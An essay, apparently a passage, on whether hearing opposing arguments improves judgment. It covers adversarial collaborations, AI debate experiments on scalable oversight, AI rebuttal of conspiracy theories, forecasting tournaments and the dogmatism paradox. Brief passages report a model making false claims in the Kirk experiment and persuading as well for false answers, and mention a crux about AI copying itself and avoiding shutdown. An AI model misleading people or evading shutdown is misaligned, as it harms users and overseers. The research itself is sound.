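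According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, because Schwenk compared devil's advocates with no opposition, while Nemeth mainly compared them with real opposition.

*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) tested both remedies on 201 employees and managers in three-person groups. Some groups contained a real disagreement and others didn't, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how much each group looked for information that supported its favoured option. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent one-sided searching, apparently in part because it affected how confident the groups were. This fits the earlier finding that people who feel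 sure of a judgment ask for less information about it.

### Opponents who design a test together

Even sincere opponents can argue for decades without settling anything. Researchers choose their own methods and definitions, and according to *Keep your enemies close*, they often choose ones that protect their preferred theory. Clark (2022) lists studies in which scientists' existing beliefs affected how they rated other people's research, and even their own.

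In an adversarial collaboration, opponents try to prevent this by planning the research together. They state where they disagree, agree on a study whose result should differ depending on who is right, and publish it jointly. Often a neutral colleague helps. Mayo, in *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, credits the term to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and connects the practice with severe testing. On this view, passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. Opponents are well placed to design such a test because each knows how the other might explain away an unwelcome result.

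One of Kahneman's own disputes was about money and happiness. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, reported that happiness kept rising above that income. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party, and published the result in 2023.

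Happiness levelled off at higher incomes among the least happy people but kept rising among happier people. Kahneman's side conceded that it had overstated the levelling off. Its yes-or-no questions could detect unhappiness but could not distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones, so its finding was about unhappiness. Killingsworth's side conceded that it had missed a real levelling off, which the average had hidden. Both had wrongly assumed that income was related to happiness in much the same way for everyone.

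This kind of outcome seems typical. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) asked scholars who had completed an adversarial collaboration how it had gone, and they most often reported a deeper understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. But the sample left out people whose collaborations collapsed, so the method probably works less smoothly than these scholars' experience suggests. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman said, "People don't change their minds." The published study can still help readers who have not yet taken a side.

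### Hearing one adviser or two

The value of a second advocate is hard to measure when the advocates are people, because they differ in skill and knowledge. Having two copies of one AI model argue opposite sides removes this problem. Researchers run such debates mainly to learn how people could supervise AI systems more knowledgeable than themselves, but the results are also relevant to people reading one-sided cases.

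Judges have to choose between two answers. Some hear one adviser, whom the researchers assign to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Others hear two debaters, one arguing for each answer.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The advisers and debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed which quotations were real. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged claims about the disease. The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used little-known scientific topics on which many people start with a false belief.

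| Accuracy of human judges | Before hearing one adviser | After | Before hearing two debaters | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 60% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |

(In the first row, the 60% comes from judges who answered without any help.)

Accuracy was highest in the story experiment, partly because the debaters gave judges evidence they otherwise lacked. Judges who went wrong after hearing one adviser had usually failed to get the important quotations out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. Errors after a debate usually happened because the debater with the right answer had argued badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that advisers in another experiment had also misled judges by obscuring the relevant evidence, as the art dealer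 did. In the debates, the second debater had the rival dealer's role.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for instance by having them write up to 16 versions of each argument and use the most convincing one. AI judges became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was more persuasive. AI judges were less accurate without the quotations, because a debater with the wrong answer could more easily make things up.

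#### Changing minds and correcting them

A lone adviser can change many minds without making people any more accurate. The percentages that Rahman and colleagues report imply these totals:

| | Sessions | Judge switched to the right answer | Judge switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 448 | 79 | 85 |
| Two debaters | 448 | 74 | 43 |

The lone advisers were more persuasive, changing the judge's answer in 164 sessions compared with 117 for the debaters. But slightly more than half of the changes with one adviser were for the worse, while 63% of those with two debaters were for the better.

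Advisers were somewhat more persuasive when they were right. When they argued against the judge's first answer, they changed the judge's mind in 75% of the sessions where that answer was wrong and 51% of those where it was right. Being persuaded was therefore only weak evidence that the first answer was wrong, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Because judges' first answers were right more often than not, judges who were talked out of them ended up right just 47% of the time.

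Hearing two debaters also improved calibration. Judges who did so had an average Brier score of 0.231, compared with 0.335 for those who heard one adviser. The one-adviser group would have scored better by answering 50% every time. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy was much higher with two debaters (71%) than with one adviser (56%). Among sceptics the advantage was about 5 points, which could have been chance.

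Carro and colleagues collected fewer judgments in each condition, and the 16-point improvement they found is less impressive than it looks. Judges who heard a debate started below 50%, so they would have gained almost 9 of those points by abandoning false beliefs and guessing. With about 90 judges in that condition, their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. But letting groups vote after seeing a debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the debate in small groups added nothing.

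#### When a second advocate did not help

All three experiments compared debate with an adviser who was wrong half the time. Most authors are probably more reliable than that. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate beat this kind of adviser on all nine sets of questions they gave to AI judges. They admit that the adviser was easy to beat.

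In another version, the adviser chose its own answer, and it was right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the type of question. Debate then lost much of its advantage, and on questions about a text the judge couldn't see, judges were more accurate with the lone adviser. Judges who heard only the adviser were convinced about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Judges who heard a debate were much better at spotting wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones. So a second advocate is most valuable when the first is likely to be wrong.

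Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit from debate when the judge already had all the information. On questions about a text, judges who read the text did better than judges who heard a debate about it. When a reader can easily look at the original evidence, doing so may be more useful than hearing two people argue about it.

Debate can make a judge who was doing well without it less accurate. In the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could have been chance. If the debater with the right answer is the more convincing one 75% of the time, a judge who was right 60% of the time without debate can gain by siding with the more convincing debater. A judge who was right 85% of the time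 will lose accuracy that way, unless they also keep using what they already knew.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a format closer to ordinary criticism. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In three of the five pairs of models tested, the critic made judges substantially better, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

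In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also did much less checking themselves once they had a critic's opinion, and treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, but people could easily make the same mistake. A reader who finds a hostile review learns much more by checking whether its objection is correct than by merely noting that experts disagree.

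A single critique gave the judges nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and human judges in the story experiment did no better when they could question the debaters. This is encouraging for adversarial reading, since a critic's article gives readers a good opening argument but no chance to question the critic or hear further rebuttals. But these judges had no position to defend, and committed believers may have replies that a single article doesn't address.

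### Whether debaters learn from each other

Debaters seem to learn less from a debate than their judges do. The human debaters assigned sides at random still disagreed almost as much after hearing each other for an hour as they had before.

AI debaters can become more confident as they exchange rebuttals. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models, with three speeches a side. After each speech, the models privately stated how likely they were to win:

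| Average stated chance of winning | After first speech | After last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Against a different model | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Against a copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Against a copy, after being told that the chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances must average 50%. By the end of the debates between different models, the models' estimates of their own chances were 33 points too high on average, and in 61.7% of those debates both sides put their own chances at 75% or more.

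The timing of the question could explain some of this. The models gave each number just after writing a speech that their opponent had not yet answered, so they had seen more of their own case than of the other side's. But this imbalance was greatest after the first speech, when they had seen nothing from the opponent, so it should have made their confidence fall during the debate rather than rise.

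The models were estimating their chances of winning, not the chance that the motion was true. They had also been told to argue for one side, and newer models have since replaced them. College debaters in an earlier study gave themselves a similar 65% chance on average, so starting out overconfident isn't unique to models.

Later work on questions with right answers found something similar. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), models' confidence after a second round of discussion correlated at 0.69 with their confidence after the first, but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. When they were at least 90% confident, they were right about 58% of the time. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports that models defending an answer expressed no uncertainty after criticism, but they had been told to be confident, so this is weaker evidence.

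### Rebutting conspiracy theories

AI models can also tailor rebuttals to a particular person. In experiments published in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A model then tried to talk them out of it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Follow-up experiments suggested that the facts and evidence in the model's replies caused most of the drop.

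Those theories were mostly old, so the model could draw on years of published rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of two shootings, when little evidence was available. The shootings were the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments included 472 and 1,042 people who suspected a conspiracy.

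Some participants discussed their theory with a model instructed to reduce their belief in it. Others read a list of 15 facts about the shooting, and the rest debated with a model about whether cats or dogs make better companions.

| Extra fall in belief after discussing the theory (0–100 scale) | Trump | Kirk |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with talking about cats and dogs | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
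| Compared with reading the list of facts | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |

The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average. Someone who had been 70% sure would still be 63% sure after a 7-point fall, so most people did not abandon their theory. The conversation may have worked better than the list because the model could respond to each person's own reasons. If so, answering back is useful with believers, even though it did little for neutral judges. But a conversation differs from a list in other ways, such as how much attention it demands.

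Hardly anything was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model's replies relied less on facts than they did in conversations about older theories, and more on advice to be cautious while the facts were unclear.

The evidence that people became more sceptical of later theories was mixed. Two months later, those who had discussed the Trump theory were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. The Kirk conversations had no detectable effect on people's beliefs about a church shooting soon afterwards.

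A fall in belief is an improvement only if the theory is false. The model had instructions to argue against whatever theory a person described, so it was a clever arguer whose conclusion didn't depend on the evidence. In the 2024 experiments, a fact-checker rated 127 of 128 of the model's claims as true, but a one-sided case can mislead with true statements. In 34 of the conversations in the Kirk experiment, the model wrongly said that Kirk had not been murdered. Costello and colleagues also warn that someone could use the same method to spread conspiracy theories, as an earlier experiment had shown with older theories.

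To measure how much the truth helps a persuader, researchers need to assign some persuaders to argue for false claims. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) did this and found that AI models were as persuasive when arguing for false answers as for true ones if listeners had little confidence in their own answers. False answers were less persuasive to people who were already confident of the truth, though this difference was smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones. But confidence was a poor guide to who should resist persuasion, because 45% of the answers that people had been at least 90% sure of were wrong.

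## What forecasting tournaments show about considering opposing views

Researchers could score those answers only because they already knew which ones were right. In the disputes where people most need to hear the other side, the right answer is rarely known. But researchers can score forecasts without knowing the answer in advance. When people estimate the chance that a president will lose office by spring, they can't look up the answer, but researchers can check their estimates against what happened once spring comes.

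In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same events, and the organisers publish their Brier scores. If considering opposing views makes people more accurate, those who do more of it should get better scores.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

The claim that people who consider opposing views forecast better goes back largely to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock asked professionals to estimate the probability of political events up to five years ahead, such as a non-violent end to apartheid or a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that the experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that they were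 also persistently overconfident, and that people forecasting outside their own field did no worse than those forecasting within it.

Some experts did better than others. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing and use it to explain as much as they can, and foxes, who know many smaller things and combine them as the case requires. The foxes were less overconfident. A hedgehog who thinks economic interests drive all politics can readily explain any event, including those a critic brings up, so they have little reason to revise the theory.

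Tetlock compared people who already thought in different ways, so the foxes may have differed from the hedgehogs in other respects too. The experts also received no reward for accuracy and little feedback on their forecasts.

### The intelligence tournament

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started a tournament that gave forecasters some of what Tetlock's experts had lacked. Five university groups competed to forecast world events most accurately. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, included Tetlock and Barbara Mellers.

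Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the project's volunteers on 199 events over two years. One question was whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in the first three months of 2012. The average volunteer was on the right side of 50% on three-quarters of days, compared with 47% of days for guessing.

This was skill as well as luck. The researchers picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions, and the first group stayed well ahead of the second for the rest of the two years. That left the question of what the good ones had in common:

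| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Updating forecasts more often | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Spending longer on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Higher scores on intelligence tests | 0.22 |
| More political knowledge | 0.22 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Describing oneself as a fox | 0.09 |
| Less need for quick, definite conclusions | 0.03 |

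Actively open-minded thinking means weighing arguments without undue bias from one's own beliefs, and recognising that one's judgment may be wrong. It is the closest item in the table to the norm of hearing the other side, and its correlation with accuracy was real but weak, at 0.10. At that level, the more open-minded of two randomly chosen forecasters will be the more accurate about 53% of the time. Once the researchers allowed for intelligence, political knowledge, training and teams, the link was too small to distinguish from chance in one analysis and barely significant in another.

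The questionnaire may partly explain why the correlation is so weak. It had only seven items, and the volunteers rated themselves at 5.9 out of 7 on average, which leaves little room to tell them apart. But correcting for the unreliability of the measurements raises the correlation only to about 0.13. People may also be poor judges of their own open-mindedness, in which case measuring their behavior would work better than asking them to rate themselves.

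Frequent updating had the strongest link to accuracy, but it doesn't necessarily show that forecasters considered opposing views, because they can update often by following the news without reading anyone who disagrees. Part of the link also comes from how the researchers calculated accuracy. They averaged all the forecasts a person made on a question, and forecasts get easier as the deadline approaches, so frequent updaters had more late forecasts in their average. When Mellers and colleagues looked only at first forecasts, the advantage of frequent updaters disappeared.

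### Where the forecasters were overconfident

The volunteers were much better calibrated than people in most laboratory experiments. Moore and colleagues looked at nearly 500,000 forecasts from three years of the tournament. On average, forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

The project had assigned volunteers at random to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive or not receive an hour of training in probability. (Small mismatches in the table come from rounding.)

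| Condition | Average confidence | Forecasts correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training mainly lowered confidence, while teams mainly raised accuracy. Teams on their own did not reduce overconfidence by enough to rule out chance.

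Even the untrained people working alone did quite well. One reason may be that the website required everyone to give a probability for each possible outcome, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. This mildly forces people to consider the alternatives, and it could have helped the British analysts whose probabilities for four tribes added up to more than 150%.

The remaining overconfidence was greatest among people who were very sure, which is where the norm of seeking rebuttals applies. Nearly 8% of forecasts expressed complete certainty, and only 84% of those came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. The worst results came from people who were almost certain early on, before most of the relevant news had arrived.

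Overconfidence explained only a small part of the difference in accuracy between good and bad forecasters. Correcting a forecaster who is too confident by 4.3 points on every yes-or-no question improves their Brier score by only about 0.002, so anything that made forecasters much more accurate must have done more than reduce their overconfidence.

### Whether good forecasters write "however"

Many forecasters explained their forecasts in writing, so researchers can check whether they considered more than one side. *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* (Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues, 2022) used software to score these explanations on a scale from 1 to 7. A text scores 1 if it treats the question as simple and one-sided, 3 if it develops at least two perspectives, and 7 if it works out in detail how the perspectives interact.

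One question asked whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range in the summer of 2019. One forecaster wrote that the country had just tested shorter-range missiles, was not afraid to test, and would probably do it again to annoy its opponents. This explanation scored 1.5 because every reason in it favored a launch. Another forecaster thought that North Korea might want to regain the world's attention, as it had with its tests in 2017, but that too much attention could get it into trouble with China, and concluded that a launch was possible but not very likely.

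The software also separates two kinds of complexity. Dialectical complexity comes from weighing conflicting perspectives, as the second forecaster did. Elaborative complexity comes from adding reasons that support each other. Karvetski and colleagues associate the first with more "howevers" and the second with more "moreovers". A long, sophisticated one-sided case can have plenty of elaborative complexity and no dialectical complexity.

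Researchers first scored 27,507 explanations from 485 people in a 2019 tournament. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.20 with dialectical complexity (considering conflicting reasons) and 0.11 with elaborative complexity (adding supporting reasons). People who wrote more were also slightly more accurate (0.12), and longer texts scored higher on both kinds of complexity, so length could explain part of both correlations. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the correlations with length held constant are about 0.16 for dialectical complexity and 0.04 for elaborative complexity. This is some of the best evidence that conflicting reasons are more useful than additional supporting ones.

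In 69,263 explanations from the intelligence tournament, the correlation between accuracy and dialectical complexity, or how much a forecaster weighed conflicting views, was 0.28. This means that if two forecasters were picked at random, the one with the higher complexity score would be the more accurate about 59% of the time. Scores on the open-mindedness questionnaire predicted accuracy considerably less well. Words that express uncertainty, like "maybe" and "perhaps", were also a less dependable sign, since they correlated with accuracy in the 2019 tournament but not in the earlier one.

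Karvetski and colleagues compared considering opposing views with using base rates, which means asking how often something similar has happened before, such as how many medium-range missiles North Korea has launched in recent years. Using base rates correlated with accuracy at 0.18 in the 2019 tournament and 0.32 in the earlier one, so the two habits were about equally good signs of a good forecaster. Forecasters can use both, since a base rate is often the best reply to a vivid one-sided story.

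The software can't identify where a perspective came from. The second forecaster may have read an analyst who expected no launch, or may have thought of China unprompted. These correlations also don't show that writing "however" makes anyone more accurate. Clever, knowledgeable people who spend longer on a question would probably forecast better and notice more considerations on each side.

### What the experiments changed

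Training and teams provide better evidence of cause and effect because the project assigned them at random, but each changed several things at once.

The project encouraged team members to challenge one another's forecasts with evidence and argument, especially when they disagreed. But the members also shared news articles, divided up the research, and knew that others would read their reasons. Any of these could have made their forecasts more accurate. Training warned people about overconfidence and confirmation bias, but it also taught them to look for base rates, average several estimates, and use statistical models.

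In the first year, one group worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. Teams did better than this group, so team members seem to have gained from exchanging reasons and information as well as from learning that others disagreed. Another group was trained to imagine more possible futures and take them seriously, which is close to considering the opposite. This training was less effective than training in probability, and the project dropped it after a year.

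Teams also wrote explanations with slightly more dialectical complexity, which suggests that they considered more views. But after allowing for length, the increase was 0.08 points on the 7-point scale, about as much as a forecaster could expect to gain by writing 13 more words. It seems too small to explain much of the teams' advantage. The comparison is also not truly random, because it includes only people who chose to write enough explanations. In the first year, the project assigned about 200 people to work alone without training, and only 14 of them qualified.

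In the fourth year, the project judged some forecasters on how well their explanations followed a ten-point checklist, which included looking for other perspectives that might reveal blind spots. These forecasters wrote about 20 more words per forecast but were only slightly more accurate. As with the trivia questions, having people write longer explanations did not help much by itself.

A cleaner test would give every forecaster the same question and facts, then randomly assign some to read a good argument against their forecast and others to read an equally long argument for it. If the first group's Brier scores improved more, the difference would have to come from the opposing argument.

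### Four months of argument about existential risk

Forecasters in the intelligence tournament predicted events at most a year or two away. Tetlock and others at the Forecasting Research Institute have since studied people who disagree about much more distant events. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, the Good Judgment Project's name for the top performers in its own tournament.

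The organisers rewarded participants for sharing persuasive arguments. Even so, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI specialists and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views on AI in four months of discussion. At the end, the median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

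Critics of the tournament offered several explanations. Participants had dozens of other questions to answer, and discussion had declined in some teams. Many of the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and perhaps the specialists they talked to weren't the best people to make the case.

### Eight weeks on one question

The institute tested these explanations in an adversarial collaboration, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, most of whom researched it. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years.

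The sceptics started by reading a series of essays on why AI might be dangerous. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, where each had to summarise the other's views. Participants also argued on an online forum, and most of the sceptics attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

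| Median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

The fall of five percentage points and the rise of two-hundredths of a point were similar changes in terms of odds, though the fall looks far bigger. The median sceptic moved as if they had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of a catastrophe, and the median worried participant as if they had seen evidence with a ratio of 1.3 against it. The worried group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end.

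Even this convergence may have had little to do with the discussions. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one clearly credited evidence, having learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them. No comparison group made the same forecasts without talking to the other side, so nobody knows how much the two groups would have moved anyway.

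### Why the forecasts barely moved

Ignorance of the other side's case does not explain the disagreement well. At the end, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave very similar lists. Both said, for example, that killing everyone would be very hard, and that nobody yet knew how to make an advanced AI system reliably do what people want. A few participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them. People can also list an argument without giving it proper weight, as the competition debaters did.

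The institute chose its participants in a way that made agreement less likely. It recruited the sceptics from people in the earlier tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. They had remained unconvinced after four months of argument, and had presumably already allowed for many of the arguments they were about to hear.

Someone who starts with a very low probability also shouldn't expect to move far from it. By conservation of expected evidence, a person at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher. To get from 0.1% to 25%, they would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 330, and it would be hard for an argument about the distant future to provide evidence that strong.

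To find out what evidence would bring them closer, the participants looked for cruxes, questions that would have an answer by 2030 and would shift people's views on the risk by 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5.

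So most of the disagreement did not depend on anything the participants expected to learn by 2030. Looking further ahead revealed more about it:

| Median answer | Worried participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI outperforms people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Chance that AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
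| Chance that AI does severe harm to humanity in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year by which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

Severe harm in the third row includes extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in people's well-being. The two sides were close on that question. They disagreed mostly about how soon such harm might come and how likely people were to survive it.

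The groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out many large animals. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of a real system behaving dangerously. Eight weeks of discussion about AI gave neither group much reason to change how much it trusted such theoretical arguments in general.

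One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only when they have learned something important, but they also raise the possibility of motivated reasoning. Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored soon, so these forecasters lacked the pressure to be accurate that scoring created in the intelligence tournament.

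Scientists who run experiments with their opponents seem a little more willing to change their minds, or at least to say they have. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% called it complicated. These scholars had new data, whereas the participants in the AI project mostly had each other's arguments.

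The groups' failure to agree doesn't show that either reasoned badly. Either the sceptics or the worried participants may have been right not to change their estimates, depending on how large the true risk is. The outcome that would settle this won't be known for decades, if ever.

### How the forecasts have turned out so far

Some of the shorter forecasts from the persuasion tournament have now come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers 38 of its 172 questions. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more:

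| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI reached the score it did on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The same for MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| The same for QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

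The specialists gave each of these outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists' view of AI progress, but this overstates the evidence because all four results depended on how fast the same kind of AI model improved.

Over all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the specialists more so. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. A superforecaster who had moved towards the specialists' forecasts would therefore have done better on AI and worse on hydrogen. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one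 that extended the current trend.

The institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the results also don't show which side to trust about the long run. The institute can check again in 2030, when the next group of questions comes due.

Although hardly anyone changed their mind, participants could still benefit from people they disagreed with by combining their forecasts. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Some of that gain would come from averaging any group of people, because their random errors cancel out. But the median also falls between forecasters who are wrong in opposite directions, even if neither changes their mind.

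## When it is reasonable not to follow a convincing counterargument

It is sometimes reasonable to reject an argument without being able to answer it, so someone who hears the other side for eight weeks and hardly changes their mind may not be stubborn. People who see a magician pull a rabbit from an empty hat don't start believing in magic, even if they have no idea how the trick works. Philosophers have found it hard to say when this is reasonable without also letting people ignore all the evidence against their beliefs.

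### The dogmatism paradox

Saul Kripke raised the problem in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972, and Gilbert Harman published a version of it the next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a parked car and a reliable colleague called Doug:

1. You know that your car is in the car park.
2. If your car is there, any evidence that it isn't there is misleading.
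3. So if Doug reports that a truck towed away a car just like yours, his report is misleading.
4. Doug reports exactly that.
5. So his report is misleading.

It seems sensible to disregard evidence that you know is misleading, so you disregard Doug. You do the same when the towing company rings, and again when you walk over and can't see your car. Each step looks sound, but together they let anyone who knows something ignore all evidence against it.

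Harman replied that new evidence can change what a person knows. Before Doug speaks, you may know that the car is there and that any report that it isn't would be misleading. But his report gives you a reason to doubt that the car is there. If you no longer know that the car is there, you no longer know that his report is misleading.

Suppose that on 1,000 days like this one, a truck tows your car on 10. Doug reports a tow on 8 of those days and mistakenly reports one on 2 of the other 990. The third step is false only on the 8 days when he correctly reports a tow, so in the morning you can be 99.2% sure of it, mainly because Doug usually has nothing to report. But he is right on 8 of the 10 days when he does report a tow, so once you hear him you should be 80% sure that the car has gone.

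Roy Sorensen made a similar point about the conditional "if Doug reports a tow, he is wrong". Normally a person who knows that A implies B can conclude B on learning A. This conditional can't be used that way, because learning that Doug has reported a tow removes the reason for believing the conditional. Other reasons for ignoring evidence still hold after it arrives. For example, an auditor who learns that a company will send a biased list of facts can still discount the list when it comes, because receiving it doesn't make it less likely to be biased.

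Kripke noticed that a quick-thinking dogmatist could get around Harman's reply by avoiding Doug altogether. Good's theorem counts against this, since evidence that takes no time or effort to get and use can't be expected to harm someone who handles it properly. The philosopher Bob Beddor adds that it is irrational to intend to do something you foresee will be irrational, so you shouldn't plan to avoid the evidence either. These arguments are weaker when the evidence takes a lot of time to study.

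Harman's reply also doesn't cover weak evidence. Someone who knows that a coin is fair may still know it after ten heads in a row. But if they began with a one-in-a-million suspicion that it had two heads, they should now put the chance at about 1 in 1,000. Ignoring weak evidence does the most harm when it accumulates. Suppose you are 99.9% sure of a claim and hear ten independent counterarguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 2 against it. Each alone would lower your confidence only to 99.8%, so you might dismiss them one by one, but together they should lower it to about 49%.

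Scientists can make this mistake with data. When Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher measured the basic unit of electric charge using tiny droplets, they discounted some drops that gave implausible values. This made the measurement more precise, and in 1923 it helped Millikan win a Nobel Prize. When the physicist Gerald Holton read Millikan's notebooks in 1978, he was shocked at how many conflicting results Millikan had left out. The philosopher Rachel Fraser thinks such editing is viciously circular, because the researcher uses a belief to remove the data that conflict with it and then counts the remaining data as support for that belief.

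### Fantl's defence of closed-mindedness

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, accepts part of what the dogmatist says. He calls an argument apparently flawless if a person has spent time on it, finds every step compelling and can't say what is wrong with it. To be open-minded towards an argument, in Fantl's sense, you must be willing to lower your confidence if this happens. He thinks that people sometimes shouldn't be willing. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, gives the reasoning in three steps:

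1. People can know that a controversial claim is true even when they face an apparently flawless argument against it.
2. When people know something, they should do whatever it gives them a decisive reason to do. Someone who knows that a glass contains petrol shouldn't drink from it.
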